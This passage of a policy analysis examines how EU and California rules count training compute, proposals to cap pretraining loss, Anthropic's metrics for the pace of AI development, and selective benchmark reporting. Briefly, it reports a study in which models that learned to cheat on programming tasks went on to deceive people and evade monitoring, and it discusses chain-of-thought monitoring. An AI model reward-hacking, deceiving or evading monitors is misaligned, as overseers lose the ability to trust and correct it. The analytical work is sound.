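The Commission says it allows the margin partly because a run's compute is hard to forecast before the run is finished. It also expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, so the margin does not entitle them to report the lowest plausible number. However, the guidelines apply the threshold to the developer's estimate, not to the top of its error range. A more cautious rule would require notice whenever 1.3r exceeds 10^25.

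A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so. Developers reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins, and some will have to give notice before they start training. A developer whose estimate is too low to require notice must keep tracking the total throughout the model's development. The notice must give the number of operations to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the developer.

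This arrangement gives the Commission the least information about models reported just below the threshold, where it needs information most because the choice of counting method can decide whether the duties apply. A developer that calculates 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to explain its calculation, although no reasonable change in method would bring the model below the threshold. A developer that calculates 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notice or explanation. The Commission can request that developer's technical documentation, but it would first have to suspect that the calculation needs checking.

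### What goes into the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list of what to count impossible because training methods vary and change too quickly, but it settles whether several disputed items count.

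The computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, counts only if the public cannot obtain the data. This includes computation spent on discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data on the grounds that a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is true of text scraped from the web, but not of a dataset the developer made itself. The exemption does not exclude a developer that publishes its own dataset shortly before training on it.

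Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total, even if the same company trained both. But when a developer merges several models into one, it must add up the compute used to train all of them. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

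Developers may also leave out compute used for safety tests and for research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. That seems to cover most abandoned training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples, because a company that trains five versions of a model and sells the best selects from its own output just as one that generates 100 samples and keeps ten does.

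Reinforcement learning is the least settled item. The computation used to adjust the model's parameters clearly counts, and the computation used to train a separate model that scores the attempts does not. The guidelines contain no explicit rule for the computation the model uses to generate those attempts. The general principle and the comparison with synthetic data both suggest that it should count, but a developer that wanted a lower figure could argue that discarded attempts never changed a parameter. Orrick's summary of the California law includes reinforcement learning in the total but is no more specific about the attempts.

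### Seven principles and a model near the threshold

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, looked for a way to count that would leave less room for such arguments. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, when the only open guidance they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recalculated results and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues thought this would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. They proposed seven principles instead:

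1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spent on the project, including abandoned branches and the training of teacher models.
2. Leave out resources that others have made openly available, such as a free model. Regulators may want to count a resource that the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the project began.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
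4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which is enough to trigger the duty.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The second principle would close the gap for self-published synthetic data. The sixth conflicts with California's approach, which exempts a developer from the fuller duties if it stays below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold.

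The first and third principles are harder to apply than they look. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, its main run takes 9.0 × 10^24 operations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes two operations per parameter per token. The developer trains it on the best half trillion of those tokens, which takes six operations per parameter per token. The developer also abandoned one branch of the project and used a large teacher model.

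| Computation | Operations (× 10^24) | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 9.0 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning, adjustments | 0.6 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts | 0.8 | No explicit rule | Count |
| Abandoned branch | 1.5 | Probably leave out | Count |
| Training the teacher | 40 | Leave out | Count |

Under the guidelines, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 without the attempts and 10.4 × 10^24 with them, so the presumption of systemic risk depends on an item that no explicit rule covers. The permitted margin of error is larger than the difference between these totals, since a report of 9.6 × 10^24 would be acceptable for a true value of up to about 12.5 × 10^24.

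The first principle removes the doubt by bringing the total to 51.9 × 10^24, but it can also inflate the totals of small models. Suppose the developer used the same teacher for a small phone model that took 10^23 operations of its own. If all of the teacher's compute is included, the phone model's total is about 4 × 10^25, four times the systemic-risk threshold, although the model may be able to do very little. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would give the small model a more sensible total, but a developer could then shrink the share assigned to its most powerful student by training more students. The Commission avoided this difficulty by leaving teachers out, but this gives a capable student a low count.

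If 0.5 of the 10.4 went into teaching the model to refuse criminal requests, the third principle would exempt that work and the total would fall to 9.9, below the threshold again. The exemption is useful because without it, a developer just under the threshold has a reason to skip the last round of safety training. But the same training data often make a model both safer and more useful, and the developer decides how to label them. Casper and colleagues recognise the risk of false labels and would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can check, so the third principle depends on the fifth.

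### Microsoft's case for a lower count and a higher threshold

A week before the Commission presented a draft of the guidelines to the EU's member states, the German economics ministry received an unsigned paper titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The AI Act entry in the German parliament's lobby register lists the paper as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, with the date 23 June 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

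Microsoft accepted compute as an imperfect measure for the time being, and preferred it to the amount of data or money. But it asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely include an entire synthetic dataset in the final training material, and cannot feasibly isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. It also wanted the EU to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, arguing that 10^25 would capture less capable models than the law intended.

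The final guidelines, dated 18 July, kept the threshold and still count the computation used to generate synthetic data. The Commission also included discarded samples, so a developer can count all the computation it used to generate a dataset and does not need to isolate any part of it. Microsoft's objection is stronger where a company uses one dataset for several models, because the guidelines do not explain how to divide the computation among them.

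On other points the final text is closer to what Microsoft wanted. The company had asked for flexible estimation methods, and the Commission allows any method within the margin. Microsoft had also objected to a draft rule that would have added the compute used for a modification to the original model's compute. Under that rule, a small company that modified a model just under 10^25 could have become responsible for a systemic risk after a trivial change, and might have skipped minor safety improvements to avoid this. The final test for modified models uses the one-third rule and does not add the two amounts. Other companies may have made the same requests, so the match does not show that Microsoft caused the changes.

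### What Anthropic's figure implies

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of another developer, Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of those models' training compute had typically been too high. His account gives a way to judge what a threshold of 10^26 would have done.

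According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Anthropic's method of counting therefore seems close to California's, but its statement leaves open how it treated synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned runs.

On that count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below California's threshold of 10^26. The law may well still cover the company, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But any duty that applies separately to each frontier model would not cover the others, even those that advanced the state of the art.

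In Europe, models between 10^25 and 10^26 remain subject to the presumption of systemic risk. Microsoft, which worried in 2025 that the 10^25 threshold would catch models of little concern, proposed 10^26 instead. Anthropic's figure shows that this higher threshold would have excluded most of the year's Claude models from the presumption, including some of the most capable models in the world. The Commission could still have designated them one at a time, but it would have had to make the case itself.

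The statement is also awkward for anyone who hoped to check such figures from outside. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He had worked partly from the prices and profit margins of AI services, which give a clue to the size of a model if one assumes how efficiently the chips run. After Kaplan's article he revised the number of parameters in use for each token from 650 billion to 450 billion, and the number of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. Put into the formula, his old values give

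6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26,

and his new ones give

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

Modest changes to two values that no outsider can observe reduced the estimate by a factor of four, moving it below California's threshold. Nesov also lowered his assumption about how efficiently the chips run, and he now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. His revision relies on the company's own statement, so it cannot be used to check that statement.

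Outside estimates of training compute could expose a company that reported a tenth of its real total, but they could not settle whether a model took 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26. A company accused of under-reporting can also now answer that outsiders usually guess too high. Records from cloud companies or from the chips would be better evidence, but someone would need the right to see them.

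### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold as a first filter, rather than as the sole basis for how a government treats a model. A developer that exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator, and the model would then undergo evaluations and risk assessments to determine which safeguards it needs. They would also combine compute with other measures.

A compute threshold can work as an initial filter even if it catches harmless models, as long as the next step demands little of developers. Under European law, however, the full set of systemic-risk duties begins at the threshold, and a developer that contests its classification must comply in the meantime. For small developers, California's requirements are closer to a filter, because these developers only have to publish a high-level report.

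The research group Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold will catch more models each year as developers use more compute. A regulator must then either cope with a great many models or raise the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build, would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The threshold would save the EU's AI Office little work if the office had to examine each of them closely.

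Epoch AI's argument supports a higher threshold, while Anthropic's figure supports a lower one. Nesov supposes, for illustration, that an earlier Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that better methods have since made training about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, right at California's threshold, and any further gain in efficiency would put the model below it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing some of the most capable.

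For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. A harmless model above the threshold creates some paperwork for its developer and takes up some of the regulator's time, but the EU has a procedure for releasing it from the duties. The regulator may never notice a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Forecasts that too many models will cross the threshold also depend partly on outside estimates of compute. If other companies' models resemble Anthropic's, those estimates are too high and fewer models will cross than Kumar and Manning expected. On present evidence, regulators should be slow to raise the thresholds and should look for a second trigger that would catch efficient models.

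Both jurisdictions can revise their rules. The Commission can change the EU's thresholds and add benchmarks and other indicators. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027, with another due every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Kaplan's article gives the department a reason to re-examine the 10^26 threshold, although the evidence comes from a company regulated under that definition.

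### Documented and possible gaming

Casper and colleagues looked for loopholes, but the one developer they give as an example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had not misled a regulator. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its DeepSeek-V3 model. It had improved the model by distillation from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure did not include the cost of training R1. DeepSeek had not published that cost either, so nobody could work out how much including it would have added. This is a documented case of a developer counting narrowly in public, but it concerned money, and no legal duty depended on the figure.

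The companies' efforts to influence the rules are also documented. The Frontier Model Forum published a counting method that would leave out discarded branches, and Microsoft asked for a lower count and a higher threshold. Neither effort involved a false figure. Companies are entitled to argue for rules that suit them, and some of Microsoft's criticisms were sound.

Other forms of gaming are possible under the European guidelines, but the only evidence for them is that the text allows them. A developer could publish a synthetic dataset just before using it, put most of its computation into a teacher model that it never sells, or stop the main run a few percent early. It could also hand a model to another company for further training that uses less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines count work done on the original developer's behalf, so this would work only if the second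 company were truly independent. All of these would involve designing training around the threshold, not false reporting.

It is too early to conclude much from the lack of known cases, because the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 and a developer that stays below the threshold does not have to notify it. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend would be most useful for estimates just below the threshold. If every developer with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP had to submit one, the Commission could see whether a total of 9.6 × 10^24 came from a smaller model or from a narrower way of counting.

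## Pretraining loss and other limits proposed by the labs

A trigger that catches efficient models could measure what training achieved instead of how much computation it used. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use this measure to inform shared safety standards. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with his own company's figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. These proposals are voluntary, so a developer that crossed such a limit would be breaking a promise rather than the law.

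The exchange followed a call in September by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the leading developers to slow down together. The German site KIberblick points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that Amodei did not say how anyone would measure their speed. Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, and then the industry would set the next one. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or a program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

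OpenAI's figures show why Pachocki chose pretraining loss as his measure. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. The company's recent models are below 0.8, and KIberblick reports that they brought large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. When OpenAI's staff switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki expects more such jumps once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what the new abilities will be. He did not name a value for the first limit.

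### Loss per token and loss per byte

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that really came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss on a text of N tokens is the average:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

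The formula divides the total loss by N, which depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 260. (A byte stores one ordinary English letter.) One model's tokenizer splits the text into 260 tokens, so its loss is 1.0 per token. The other model's tokenizer splits it into 340, so its loss is 0.76 per token. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematical problems. But the loss per byte is 0.26 for both models, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

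David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, raised this objection on the day of the proposal. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than they are. For *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, the software company Playcode counted 681 tokens in one file of code with OpenAI's tokenizer for its GPT-5 models and 1,178 with Anthropic's newest tokenizer. If a Claude model predicted that file as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 per token, the Claude model's loss would be 0.44 per token, far below the range that worries Pachocki.

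A limit on loss per token would also encourage developers to split text into fewer, longer tokens, as a flat token tax would. Longer tokens raise the loss per token, which keeps a developer further from the limit.

Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, since anyone with the total loss can divide it by the number of bytes. Manheim thought OpenAI should not have left it to others to explain why a common rule needed adjusting to be fair.

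Measuring loss per byte prevents a company from defining the unit, but the company still chooses the text. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Anthropic also used its own data. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Code usually has a lower loss per byte than prose because its fixed grammar and repeated names make it easier to predict. Because the companies used different text, converting both curves to loss per byte would not make their heights comparable.

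Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) do not see this as a serious obstacle. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, they argue that a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading developers. Someone would still have to decide how much of it should be code, prose or scientific writing, and a developer would gain from a mix that its models predicted poorly. The third party would also have to keep the text secret, because a developer that knew it could leave similar material out of its training to score worse. The worry with benchmarks is the opposite, that developers will train on the questions to score higher.

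In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should publish their loss figures even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within the same family. A limit could also be relative to a developer's own earlier models. Each developer could promise, for example, not to cut its loss by more than a tenth. That would favour whichever company was ahead at the start. Each developer would also have to recalculate its old figures whenever it changed its tokenizer. By Playcode's count, Anthropic's newest tokenizer produces 31% more tokens from the same code than its previous one, which would cut the loss per token by 24% with no improvement in the model.

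### The acceleration since February 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly for more than three years and then much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

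The change of pace matters for anyone setting a limit. A developer at 0.76 would need about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. A limit meant to give researchers years to improve their monitoring could start to bind within one product cycle, and the developer would foresee this before anyone else.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the curve is evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau. But there are several reasons to be cautious about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer generally produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected figure would hide some of the progress made at that point. A missing correction could not explain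 the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI concedes that it has little test data. Another possible explanation is that the test files are OpenAI's own code. If the company trained its later models on more of its other code, which is written in a similar style, they would predict the test files better without improving as much at anything else. OpenAI could check this by measuring the same 13 models on text from elsewhere.

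Two indices of general capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on their earlier trends when OpenAI's loss departed from its own. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For now, a regulator cannot tell from the loss alone whether the models of 2026 are improving seven times as fast as before or at about the same rate.

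### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, an index of overall capability that Anthropic calculates internally. The Chinese blog 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives both sets of figures:

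| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it, while o3 would have stayed well within it despite scoring 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

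Anthropic designed the index, so it is criticising a competitor's measure with one of its own. The exact scores should therefore be treated with some caution, but the conclusion does not depend on them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI developed its reasoning models in those years, so a loss limit would have captured almost none of that rapid progress. Pachocki himself had listed this problem among four weaknesses of his measure, and he wanted to combine loss with other measurements. The disagreement is therefore about how much to rely on loss.

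Kaplan also objects that developers could easily avoid the limit. He argues that they could change the training method to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In reinforcement learning, a model works through simulated tasks, called environments, and may find ways to score well that its developer never intended. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which models behaved in ways people did not want. 极客慢生活 adds that Anthropic published a study on this in November 2025. In it, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and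 evade monitoring, even in situations unlike their training.

This last objection is the most serious for a regulator. If the limit moves work from a stage that outsiders can measure to one that they can't, they may know less than before. This would be an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variety of Goodhart's law, since the regulator's action would break the link between the proxy and the danger. A measure that misses half of the progress is a less serious problem, because other measures can fill the gap.

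Kaplan's remedy is to track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These three measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but harder to define. Two auditors with the same model, text and formula would calculate the same loss, but they might design quite different tests of how well the model can evade monitoring.

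### Raising the loss on purpose

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a developer could manipulate the figure. A company could build a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes the loss on that token infinite. One Z in the test text would then make the average loss infinite, so the model would seem to be the worst ever made.

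An auditor would notice that immediately, but a developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. If a model has an average loss of 0.76 on a test text of 1,000 tokens, and a rare symbol occurs ten times in that text, the developer could train the model to give the symbol a probability of one in a million wherever it belongs. Each occurrence would then add almost 14 to the total loss. The average would rise to about 0.9, close to GPT-4's score, though few users would notice the difference.

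Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to look for such tricks by reading the training programs and the datasets. The auditors might also train the model a little more, to bring out abilities the company had deliberately hidden. In the example with the rare symbol, a list of the loss on each token would be enough, because ten tokens would account for the whole increase. For any of these checks, the company would have to give the auditors access to the model itself.

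Some changes would be hard to classify as gaming or not, even with full access. A company might have sound technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a text, instead of predicting the next token, but the model might also do worse on the standard test. Or the company might train on material that worsens the loss in a way that extra training cannot easily reverse. Larsen and colleagues accept that it may be unclear what counts as gaming in such cases, and they would want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

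They still think the limit would do some good, because blatant gaming would probably come to light and developers could then improve the standard. The proposal omits some stages of training, which makes it incomplete but not harmful, unless it replaces something better. Manheim, too, thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, except where a company deliberately sabotages its results on a known dataset. The main advantage of a limit based on loss is that it is specific enough for others to argue about and correct, whereas a promise to build only safe models would be much harder to test.

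### Caps on compute and delays before release

Critics of the proposal also worry that developers waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic gave this warning. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have discovered but not yet used. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could jump to near the original trend. A thief could also steal the methods and use them immediately.

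Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Manheim's post, thinks limiting model capabilities is a fundamentally bad approach for this reason, and that limiting loss is a bad version of it. He would limit AI research itself, and his first choice is a cap on how much computing power a company may use, whatever loss its models reach. Researchers need large numbers of chips to test new training methods, so a cap on research compute would slow the discovery and use of better methods.

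A cap on a company's total research compute also avoids several disputes over what counts as a single model's training compute. Teacher models, abandoned branches and discarded samples would all count, because the company used its research chips to produce them, and nobody would have to assign them to a particular model. Tokenizers and test texts would not matter either. Cloud companies and chip records could provide evidence from outside the developer.

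The difficult part would be separating research from a company's other uses of its chips. The same machines can answer customers' questions during the day and train models at night. A company could also save customers' conversations for later training, which would make a commercial service part of its research. Larsen and colleagues note that a company could move chips it had shifted to other work back to research and make rapid progress, so compute limits create an overhang too.

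Stein-Perlman's second choice is a deployment lag, a compulsory wait before a company uses or sells a new model. Checking this requires little more than two dates. But developers often keep adjusting a model for months, so a company could start the wait early by claiming that training had ended before the last adjustments. During the wait, the company would also have a stronger model than the public knew about.

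Larsen and colleagues would favour Pachocki's limit much more if it also restricted progress in training methods. A regulator could measure that progress by the compute needed to reach a given loss, but a developer could then exploit ambiguities in either the compute count or the loss.

### Anthropic's three published measures

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei's call for a slowdown and before the dispute over loss began, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It defines three things to track: the extent to which AI, rather than people, builds the next version of itself; how well the company can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems; and how it divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic also released a snapshot of its own figures for each and warned that they would probably change if developers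 coordinated a slowdown.

These measures cover the process of development, which loss does not measure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic wants to know whether AI is moving from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by deciding the direction of the research. Lorica would give at least as much attention to the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring as to the usual measures of model performance.

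The share of research that AI performs is the hardest of the three to define. In one project, AI might write 90% of the code, run every experiment and draft the results, while two people choose which experiments to run. AI would have done 90% of the work measured by lines of code, but almost none measured by important decisions. Both figures could be accurate, and a company could report whichever one suited it. Anthropic chose its own methods, but it published them so that other developers could apply them, which also lets outsiders see what it chose.

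Oversight raises a similar problem. Wheatley describes how one agent may pass dozens of tasks to other agents. If an agent hands out 40 tasks and a person checks only the final result, a company could report that a person reviewed the whole job, or one piece of work out of 41. The reported oversight rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 100%.

Compute allocation is the easiest to check. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and suggested that it could be important in a future slowdown. However, while outsiders can roughly estimate a company's total compute from its electricity use and number of chips, only the company's own records show how much of it went into research. A compute cap would depend on this division, so Anthropic's third measure is in effect a test of the accounting that such a cap would need.

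For now, Anthropic counts all three measures itself. It plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor these figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. This would weaken the company's control over the count, but the evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

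## Benchmark scores that developers choose and report

Benchmark scores come closer than training compute or loss to what regulators want to know, because they depend on what a finished model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks are among the tools for judging this, but no score triggers a duty by itself. When the European Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it had not yet chosen any benchmarks for this purpose, so only the compute rules required a developer to notify the Commission. The choice may take a while. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document in which the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models.

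The Commission must consider benchmarks when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, alongside its number of parameters, training data and compute. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, it should support that argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if it has not finished training. The developer bears the burden of proof, but the guidelines do not specify which benchmarks to use. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information was substantially incomplete or misleading, it can reverse its decision. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been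 able to demand access to a model and run its own evaluations, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Elsewhere, officials may consult scores but are not bound by them. An official who wants to know how far Chinese models trail American ones will probably start from published results, and the answer depends heavily on which ones they use. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue, a fellow of an AI safety research programme, put the gap between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the method.

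### The choices behind a score

When a developer announces that its new model scored 80% on a programming test, it has chosen that test from many. Baack et al. (2026) argue that the results companies highlight at release are a subset of their internal evaluations, picked to show off particular strengths. The popular tests may also not measure what a regulator needs. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks into the EU's categories of systemic risk. The benchmarks matched the categories poorly, which is unsurprising because nobody designed them with those categories in mind.

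The developer also decides what the model may use during the test. In programming tests the most important choice is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Two accurately reported scores for the same model can therefore differ, which may explain an earlier dispute. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran the same benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported (Reiter 2025). Reiter considers OpenAI's figure gamed, though he allows that the company's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified.

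Even the number of questions can vary. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 bugs because of technical problems. If a model fixed 334 of those 477, its score would be 70%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it fixed.

Developers also choose how much reasoning the model may write before it answers, and outsiders cannot always reproduce that setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B model needs more than 32,000 tokens to perform at its best on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, but some cloud companies that host it set a limit below that. Epoch AI also found that one host never received the instruction about how much the model should reason, so all three levels of effort produced the same score.

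Another AI model often grades the answers to open-ended tasks. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, eleven models graded one another's conversations. The average score a model received ranged from 0.33 to 0.63, and the average score a judge gave ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. Changing the judge could therefore move a score about as much as changing the model. The weakest model gained 12.9 points from grading itself, after a correction for its general leniency. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, used two of the competing models as judges. One barely favoured itself, but the other gave itself a bonus of about twice the gap between first and second place.

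Finally, the developer chooses which rival models to chart beside its own and where to get their scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight of the teams had rerun the competing models under one set-up. Twenty-two had copied at least some of the competitors' scores from other reports. Teams sometimes have to copy scores because they cannot run a rival's model, but readers then cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the testing. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

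### The best of several attempts

A developer can also raise a score by repeating a test. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its score will vary from one run to the next by luck alone, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

If the developer runs the whole test several times and publishes only the best result, the score it can expect to publish rises with the number of runs:

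| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
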